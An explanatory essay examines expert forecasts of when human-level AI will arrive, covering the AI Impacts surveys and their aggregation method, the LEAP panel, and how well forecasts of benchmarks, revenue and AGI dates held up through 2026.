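AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has produced the longest series of surveys asking experts when human-level AI will come. Katja Grace led them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, using nearly identical questions each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey. The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Of roughly 20,000 people, 2,778 replied.

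The researchers gave each person a random selection of the questions to keep the questionnaire short. They asked about dates in two ways. Half the respondents got three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take for the event to become that likely. The other half got three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave the probability that the event would happen within each.

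Either way, the organizers end up with three points per person, each pairing a year with a probability. They fit a gamma distribution to these points to estimate the person's probabilities for all other years. This curve starts at zero today and climbs toward 100%, and two adjustable numbers set its shape and how far it stretches out in time. For example, a respondent might give a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve that passes 50% at 20 years can reach 10% at 5 years and 90% at about 53, close to those answers.

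The last step is to average the curves. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability that the event will have happened by year t, and there are n people, the group's probability is

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) ÷ n

The published date is the year when the average of respondents' very different probability curves reaches 50%. The middle respondent may have given another year, though news reports often describe the published date as the one the typical researcher expects.

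### Four surveys, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts ran a survey in December 2024 but did not release it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the main results. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, got 2,052 replies and analyzed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | Years ahead | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
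|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | More than 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Some accounts give 2059 for the 2022 survey, because AI Impacts later cleaned the data and the result moved by a year.

The expected wait for HLMI fell by 27 years between 2016 and 2024, so these surveys don't fit the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. The HLMI date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those last two surveys.

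Researchers changed their minds much less about specific tasks. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 things, such as folding laundry, writing a hit song or building a payment site from scratch. For the 32 tasks also in the 2022 survey, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Dates less than ten years away have less room to move, which explains some of the difference. But many respondents also seem not to have based their HLMI dates on their expectations about particular abilities.

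The 2023 respondents also gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, a figure that reports usually leave out.

### The gap between tasks and occupations

Respondents to the 2023 survey predicted that full automation of labor would come 69 years after HLMI. This makes little sense if they took the definitions literally. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. Both questions included instructions to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

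In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the weirdest part of the survey was that respondents seemed to expect AI to do everything better than people and then have little effect for several generations, including two in which AI does the AI research.

Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for full automation than for HLMI, but suggest several possible reasons. They told only the people asked about HLMI to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so a respondent who feared a war or a collapse might have given a later date for full automation. People may also have thought of occupations as physical work, or answered about adoption rather than feasibility despite the instructions.

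The order of the questions may also affect the answers. Before the question on full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such a job will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the phrase "every task". Respondents most often named "computer and mathematical" jobs, so many of them seem to have thought of work like their own.

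This explanation seems the most plausible, but we still can't tell which date to believe, because thinking of concrete cases could either correct a careless first answer or make people dwell on obstacles. The gap between the answers to the two questions shrank from 104 years in 2022 to 56 in 2024, but it is still much too large for both questions to be measuring one settled opinion.

### What the wording does

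Respondents also give later dates when the organizers ask for probabilities than when they ask for years. For the 2022 survey, Grace (2022) reported an estimate of 29 years until HLMI from respondents asked for years and 46 years from those asked for probabilities. In 2023 the figures were 17 and 34 years. The gap was 17 years both times, which is more than either estimate changed between the two surveys, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

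AI Impacts phrases its question about human-level AI in two ways and gives equal weight to the two groups of respondents, which is sensible because nobody knows which group is more accurate. Its estimate of 2047 is therefore a compromise between groups whose answers differed by nearly two decades because of the phrasing. A survey that used only one phrasing would have hidden this difference.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the raw 2023 survey answers, before any curves were fitted to them. The table shows the median answer to each question.

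| Event | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within a given period |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| Full automation of labor | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years when asked for a year, but within 40 years when asked for probabilities. For full automation, the answers were closer, at least at the 10% level. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance within 40 years in one version of the question and within 50 years in the other.

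### What the arithmetic does

Adamczewski also tested how much the published dates depend on the way AI Impacts combines the answers. Averaging the years doesn't work well because a few people gave enormous numbers, which raised the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation to 784,000 years. AI Impacts instead averages probabilities, which can't exceed 100%, but this method can also give a strange result when opinion is divided.

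Suppose five people give full automation by 2060 a probability of 0%, 0%, 2%, 10% and 90%. The mean is about 20% and the median is 2%. Both are valid summaries, but the one person who is nearly sure raises the mean a lot, while the median would still be 2% if that person had said 10%.

Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents thought full automation would almost certainly have happened, while another thought it almost certainly would not have. The published 50% date of 2116 falls between the two groups' views, and few people in either would give it as their own estimate.

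He proposed summarizing the answers differently, using the median in place of the mean, treating the questions about tasks and occupations as two versions of one question, and fitting more flexible curves. A gamma curve often cannot pass through all three of a person's points. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Using more flexible curves made little difference to the group's dates, but the other two changes mattered.

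| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labor, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His recalculated 50% date for full automation is 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.

Adamczewski had "very low" confidence that the median was an improvement and moderate confidence in combining the questions. Combining them is reasonable if both are noisy measurements of the same belief. If respondents misunderstood one of them, combining them mixes good answers with bad ones, and neither question produced the date 2073. His case against how people use the results is stronger. He found that they had reported the HLMI date far more often than the full automation date, so the public mostly heard the earlier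 of two contradictory answers.

His summary also reports that a quarter of respondents gave full automation of tasks or occupations less than a 1% chance by 2048, while another quarter gave it more than 60%. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

### Who replies

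In 2023, 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and in 2024 about 10% did. In *FAQ*, a reply to critics, Grace argues that these rates are normal for such a large survey. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A similar survey of AI researchers by another team had a 4% response rate.

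A low response rate does little harm if the people who reply resemble those who don't. Critics have mostly worried about the survey's figures on the risk of human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey might have been biased toward alarm. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In a comment on the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calculated that the true share would be only about 20% if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply.

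Differences in who took part could also skew the dates. In 2023, half of the researchers whom AI Impacts asked for a year gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to take part as everyone else, only a third of all the researchers would hold it.

Grace gives good reasons to doubt that the bias is this large. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people $50, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. People who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5%. That comparison covers risk, not dates, but it makes it less likely that enthusiasts dominated the replies.

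She also found a bias in the other direction. People with a first degree from Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than other respondents, so a more representative sample would have given a somewhat earlier date.

The series probably also underrepresents people at the companies that build the most advanced systems. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts believes this is because these companies publish less and less at the conferences it draws on. Those researchers have seen systems that others have not, though they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

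### Does knowing AI help anyone forecast it?

Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research who may lack general forecasting skills and know little about the nontechnical factors that affect progress.

The answers themselves are the best evidence of this weakness. A respondent with a well-founded view of HLMI should not give a date twice as far away just because the question asks for a probability. Grace accepts that individual predictions vary so widely that most must be quite inaccurate, but notes that the group's combined judgment could still be good. However, combining answers only cancels errors that differ from person to person, so if most researchers share a mistaken idea of how fast AI improves, a larger survey will measure that idea more precisely without correcting it.

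Her modest defense of the surveys seems right. Governments and companies act on some assumption about the pace of AI even if nobody writes it down, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are likely to be better than the unexamined guess of whoever is in charge. The surveys are also good evidence of what researchers believe, and they show that the field does not dismiss the possibility of human-level AI within a few decades.

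### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to fix some of these problems with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), surveys experts and the general public every month. AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, so a change in its dates may come partly from asking different people. LEAP returns to the same panel, so the institute can see who has revised a forecast.

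The panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, as well as superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Many of the questions concern the next few years, so that the institute can score the answers. For example, it asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028.

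When the panel started, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader commenting on the forum announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, argued that this summary did not match the relevant parts of the full report and that the institute had quite possibly misreported the result.

In spring 2026 LEAP asked about AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labor.

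Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The median answer was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Panelists then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming that it happened at all. The median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because of that assumption, these are not the years by which the panel thinks AGI is as likely as not, though headlines could easily present them that way.

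The dates leave out the 20% chance that human-level AI does not arrive this century. Multiplying each probability by 0.8 roughly accounts for that chance.

| Year | Median expert, if it happens before 2100 | Including the chance that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | About 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | About 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | About 60% |

On these figures the overall probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The calculation is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate answers.

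The condition also makes the event depend on what panelists say. The arguments of 2023 suggest that a system could pass both tests while half the panel still refused to call it AGI. The condition gives the institute a clear way to settle the question, but it probably pushes the dates later.

LEAP's target is easier than HLMI in some ways, since it excludes physical work and lets the machine cost more than a person, but its dates are later than the 2042 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in December 2024. This may be partly because LEAP requires a majority to agree, and partly because it includes economists and other people who do not build AI. Its superforecasters and experts differed by only three years.

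### What company leaders expect

The leaders of the main AI companies expect human-level AI much sooner than the surveyed experts do. In a summary of LEAP's first results, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives the leaders' dates as 2026 to 2029. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues also found that some leaders expected AGI within one to four years. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave human-level AI only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039.

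Company leaders' forecasts differ from the panel's partly because of definitions. A leader who says "human-level" rarely means that AI must beat the top tenth of professionals in every office job. The leaders also see their own unreleased systems, and they benefit from predicting early dates. Todd found that experts' forecasts for the last year and a half were too slow and company leaders' only a little too fast. This is a good reason to put more weight on the earlier part of the experts' range, but a weaker reason to accept any particular date, because errors over 18 months are little help in predicting whether AI will take three years or thirty to match the last few human abilities.

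Some researchers now go further than the company leaders. The news site Cybernews polled 103 authors of AI papers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it had not been trained for. About 22% said that AGI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. Yet 52% thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is much smaller than those of AI Impacts, and the definition is looser than HLMI or the one LEAP used, so the poll cannot show how far opinion has moved since 2024.

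## How accurate have AI forecasts proved when checked?

Most of the dates experts give for human-level AI are still in the future, so nobody can check them yet. But forecasters have also answered hundreds of smaller questions, such as what the best AI system would score on a given test by the end of a given year. Many have come due since 2021, and several groups have compared the answers with what happened.

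### How to score a forecast

A forecaster can give a range instead of a single number, such as a 90% chance that the best system will score between 30% and 50% on a test. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about nine in ten of these 90% ranges will contain the true number. A short record proves little, though, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave ten ranges would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

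Calibration is also easy to fake, because a range from 0 to 100% always contains the answer. A good scoring rule therefore penalizes wide ranges too. One common rule for 90% ranges takes the width of the range and adds 20 points for each point the true number falls outside it. Lower scores are better. The table applies this rule to three forecasts of a test score that turned out to be 40%.

| 90% range | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
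|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 50% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 20% to 38% | 18 | 2 × 20 = 40 | 58 |
| 5% to 95% | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The usual scoring rules for yes-or-no questions penalize confident mistakes most. A forecaster who gave a 2% chance to an event that happened scores far worse than one who gave it 25%. Scores also need a baseline, since forecasters add nothing if they do worse than someone who assumes that current trends will continue.

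### The tournament of 2019

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a prize tournament about AI progress on the forecasting site Metaculus. Its 111 questions had deadlines from six months to more than six years away. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

He scored the site's combined forecast against a flat guess that treats every number in the possible range as equally likely. The combined forecast beat the flat guess on about 70% of the AI questions, but its score averaged only 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus. Either AI was harder to predict than other subjects or forecasters worked less carefully on these questions.

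Prieto also checked for bias by noting where each true answer fell within the range of outcomes forecasters had considered. He found none across all 69 questions, but when he split them by subject, forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. This fits the idea that AI improves quickly on tests while its wider effects lag behind, but Prieto doubted that some of the other questions measured AI progress at all, such as those about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

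### The surprise of 2022 and 2023

Superforecasters badly underestimated language models in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran in mid-2021. They predicted scores on two difficult benchmarks a year ahead. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, they expected the best model to get 57% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from academic and professional exams, and it got 68%. On MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests, they expected 13% and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model got 50%.

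Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did. A year later he made new forecasts for July 2023. These were much more accurate, and both results fell near the middle of the range he had considered likely.

Grace's surveys of AI researchers asked about concrete abilities as well as human-level AI, and Alexander checked 32 of these milestones in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The 2016 survey looked very good. As many forecasts were too early as too late, six each, and only one milestone, beating the best people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the range between the year researchers gave a 10% chance and the year they gave a 90% chance. Alexander called this a 90% range, but it covered only 80%.

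The forecasts in the 2022 survey, which closed about three months before ChatGPT came out, were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the researchers' median date and none came later. Eight of the nine came before the year by which the researchers gave them even a 10% chance of happening. ChatGPT reached five of the milestones, which the researchers had expected to take four to ten years. They also predicted that AI would play poker at championship level in 2027, although a program had done so in 2019.

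Alexander's explanation is that many researchers had no real model of AI progress and gave whatever delay sounded reasonable, such as a few years for an easy task and about fifty for a very hard one. The date they gave for the typical milestone was three years later in 2022 than in 2016. Their delays happened to suit 2016 but were far too long in 2022. If he is right, the good result in 2016 was partly luck, and anyone who trusted the researchers because of it would have been misled.

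The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 compared experts with superforecasters. It had 169 participants and 172 questions, of which 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that four of those questions asked about AI's scores on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY, and about an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%.

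A single miss of this size could be bad luck, but four in the same direction probably are not, even though the questions are related, so one wrong belief could have caused several misses. The experts did better on these four questions, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

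Superforecasters expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually removed, and experts expected 60 times as much. A general habit of underestimating technology therefore does not explain the participants' errors about AI.

### Forecasts for 2025

The website AI Digest asked its readers to predict AI progress in 2025 and collected answers from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Epoch AI compared the predictions with the results.

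| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
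| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021, although the near-perfect result on FrontierMath overstates the forecasters' skill. OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%, while the survey was still open. People who answered before the announcement expected much lower scores, and *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3 had already beaten their median forecast for the end of 2025.

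Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and Epoch AI thought the group probably expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else. Yet they underestimated revenue by about half. This was partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date, though even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold in a year. They overestimated public concern, which hardly changed.

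### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026, Todd reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. He had joined the LEAP panel of experts and superforecasters in August 2025 and made formal predictions there. The table gives three of them.

| Measure | Todd's forecast for end of 2026 | Other forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% | Mostly lower | 94% by September 2026 |
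| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% | Mostly well below Todd's | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time | 6 hours | About 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |

The last row uses a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR rates a task by how long it takes a human expert. The forecast of about 3 hours came from LEAP's survey in April and May 2026, when the published record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

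Forecasts about programming were also much too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030. AI came close to that figure within months.

Revenue also rose faster than superforecasters expected. They thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may prove too high, although he gave a wide range.

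When Todd wrote, the results for three of his five formal forecasts were inside his ranges. The other two forecasts, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, greatly underestimated progress. If he meant his ranges to be right 90% of the time, a well-calibrated forecaster would do at least this badly about 8% of the time, so the score is weak evidence about his forecasting skill. But most of the panel made the same mistakes by larger margins.

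He ranked superforecasters and the public as furthest behind, followed by AI experts and then company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic. The leaders had an advantage because they can direct their companies toward what they predicted. Sarma and colleagues make a related point about Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace. It began as a description and became a target that the whole industry planned to meet.

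However, forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Todd agreed with most of the panel on this, writing in 2025 that most of the economy would probably continue as normal "for a while".

Some bold forecasts also failed. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several, including a bet by the programmer Victor Taelin that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems as competently as he could. Marcus correctly predicted that by the end of that year, no single system would solve more than four of the tasks he had chosen for a bet on AI progress. Forecasts typically underestimated how fast AI would progress, but the most excited people often overestimated it.

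### A proof expected in 2054

Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Less than two years later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is a Millennium Prize problem. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

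The forecast that AI would solve a famous problem in 2054 was odd even when the researchers made it. The same survey gave a 50% chance by 2042 of HLMI, a machine better than people at every task. Such a machine would be better than the best mathematicians, so it is unclear why it would take another 12 years to solve the problem.

Earlier surveys had asked when AI would prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. The tables in Alexander's article show a median forecast of 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. Although the 2022 median was 29 years earlier than the 2016 one, it was still much too late.

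LEAP's experts, who answered in 2025, came closer but also underestimated the pace of progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or helping substantially, by 2027 and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd could name few people who had expected the recent progress in mathematics. One was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, whose July 2025 forecast Marcus called "pure fantasy". The AI researcher Aidan McLau expected a solution too early, giving a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, but he was much closer than the median expert.

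### Scenarios and annual predictions

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a story describing each year from 2022 to 2026. He reviewed it in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

Kokotajlo predicted that chatbots would come first, that developers would then make models work longer before answering, and that AI assistants would become useful in 2026. He also expected revenue in 2023 to cover training costs of more than $100 million, and he expected no jump in economic growth from AI by 2026. He expected hundreds of millions of chatbot users, but by his count there are now billions.

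His largest mistake was expecting AI to make propaganda and censorship so effective that political groups would split into separate online worlds by 2026, which mostly did not happen. He thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024, but it got worse, partly because new factories took longer to build than he had assumed. He also expected developers to create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used programming, mathematics and web research.

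Kokotajlo graded his own predictions, and few of them were precise enough to score. He says he was lucky to get some of the years right. Still, he described the order of events more than a year before ChatGPT, when few people were predicting anything similar, so luck is unlikely to explain all of his success.

In April 2025 he and several co-authors published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. This time they included many numbers. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed, so 12 months in the scenario would take about 18 months in reality. A different way of averaging gave 75 to 84%, and in July they revised their main estimate to about 75%. Todd considers "AI 2027" one of the most accurate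 forecasts he reviewed, even though it was too fast overall. But it underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was making about $65 billion.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with most of the increase probably due to AI, but said it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. If the estimate is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think that in 2027 AI will probably reach the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, Kokotajlo had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*,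 put the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50% and thought others were overreacting.

The annual *State of AI Report* has the longest regular record of checked forecasts. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the following year and grades the previous ones. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, a hit rate of 48%. Predictions about companies and their products did best, while those about investment and geopolitics did worst, with only two clear hits out of eight in the forecasts up to 2024.

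The rate is hard to judge because the writers grade themselves and give no probabilities. Getting half right would be a poor result for safe predictions but a good one for unlikely events. They say their misses had more to do with timing than direction. In 2023, for example, they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion to train a single model within a year, which happened, but after the year was up.

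### Should past failure discount present forecasts?

Many people respond to new predictions of AGI by arguing that researchers have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s and the dates have passed without it. They say the people predicting it now have similar training, enthusiasm and reasons to exaggerate, so the new dates are probably too early as well.

Simon, Good and Minsky made AI predictions with dates that proved wrong, but Muehlhauser's research casts doubt on how much we can conclude from these failures. Most of the optimism came from a short period, and a few small groups made most of the recorded forecasts, so the old failures are a small and unrepresentative sample.

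The comparison with present forecasters is weaker, because Simon had a handful of small programs to reason from, while forecasters today have years of measurements of computing power, spending and test scores. Since 2021, forecasts based on such measurements have more often been too slow than too fast. But no forecast of AGI itself has reached its predicted date, and Sarma and colleagues warn that a person who predicts next year's benchmark scores well may still be bad at predicting a vague event decades away. They see no evidence on whether AI researchers or superforecasters deserve more weight, though the 2022 tournament suggests that the experts do on short-range questions about AI benchmarks. They also repeat Armstrong and Sotala's claim, which rested on a spreadsheet error, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's.

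Missed dates are good evidence that the people who gave them could not judge how long the goal would take to reach, but much weaker evidence of how far away it is now. Any invention that people predict too early will have a record of failed predictions until it arrives. Driverless taxis, for example, arrived after companies had missed the dates they gave.

Human-level AI, strictly defined, has failed to appear in each of the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop. From that record alone, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives it a chance of 1 ÷ (70 + 2), or about 1.4%, of appearing in the next year, and about 12% in the next ten years. These estimates are far below those of company leaders, and they are a sensible starting point for someone with no other information. But the rule takes no account of new methods, so it would have given the Riemann hypothesis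 about a 0.6% chance of being proved in 2026 regardless of any advances in mathematics.

Discounting a forecast can still be reasonable if the discount is based on the forecaster's record. Todd suggests that what company leaders promise within six months will take six to 18 months, and AI progress has so far run at roughly three-quarters of the speed "AI 2027" predicted. Both corrections come from forecasts that reached at most two years ahead, and nobody has tested them on longer ones.

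### What benchmarks say about dates for AGI

People who predict benchmark scores well do not agree about the long term, so their accuracy does not help in choosing between early and late dates for HLMI. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks. In the 2025 survey, those who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others but were no more accurate overall.

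One reason is that people disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of "AI 2027", and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Two people can expect the same scores next year and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive if one thinks benchmarks leave out most of what makes human work hard. RE-Bench, for example, consists of well-defined problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves very large programs and many tasks at once.

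Scores can also mislead. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 guessed missing answer options from MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test in training. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, which became public only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. These are good reasons to distrust small differences between models. They do not account for the recent progress in mathematics, because nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that could leak into the training data.

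Turning a trend into a date for AGI also requires an assumption about what score would be enough. The AI Futures Project used to extend the trend in METR's measure of task length to predict when programming would be automated. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) listed the "huge weaknesses" of this method. Nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to do before a company would rather give up its programmers than its AI, and people disagree about whether the trend is accelerating. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up the companies' own engineers, which is closer to what they want to predict but harder for outsiders to check.

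Benchmark results can still refute particular reasons for expecting AGI late. Someone who expected it after 2060 because AI would need decades to do original mathematics no longer has that reason, but may have others. Sarma and colleagues rate the general shift of forecasts toward earlier dates as a robust signal and any specific year as a weak one.

The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament is due to be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

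## How have the claims of 2023 held up, and has AGI arrived?

Most of the forecasts that researchers have checked are about test scores and company revenue. In 2023 and soon after, several prominent people also predicted dates for AGI or something close to it, and some of those dates have passed.

The table lists the best-known predictions. A prediction is met if the event the speaker described happened by the deadline, missed if it did not, and open if the deadline has not passed. Predictions that something "could" happen are too hedged to score.

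| Speaker and date | Wording | What would count | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter user siqichen, March 2023 | GPT-5 expected "to achieve agi" | Not defined | December 2023 | Missed |
| Demis Hassabis, May 2023 | "a few years, maybe within a decade away" | Human-level cognitive abilities | 2033 | Too hedged to score ("could be") |
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | "5 to 20 years but without much confidence" | AI overtakes human intelligence | 2028 to 2043 | Open |
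| OpenAI's leaders, May 2023 | "conceivable that within the next ten years" | Beyond expert skill in most fields | 2033 | Too hedged to score |
| Mustafa Suleyman, June 2023 | "largely eliminated by 2025" | Language models rarely make things up | 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, July 2023 | "five or six years" | Superintelligence | 2029 | Open |
| Dario Amodei, August 2023 | "two or three years" | Seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | August 2026 | Met |
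| Jensen Huang, November 2023 | "within the next five years" | Does about as well as an ordinary person on tests of basic intelligence | November 2028 | Met early |
| Musk, November 2023 | "less than three years" | Writes a novel as good as J. K. Rowling's, or discovers new physics, or invents new technology | November 2026 | Disputed |
| Musk, April 2024 | "probably next year, within two years" | Smarter than the smartest human | April 2026 | Missed |
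| Amodei, January 2025 | "2026 or 2027" | Better than almost all people at almost all things | End of 2027 | Open |
| Eric Schmidt, April 2025 | "within three to five years" | As smart as the best people in each field | April 2030 | Open |

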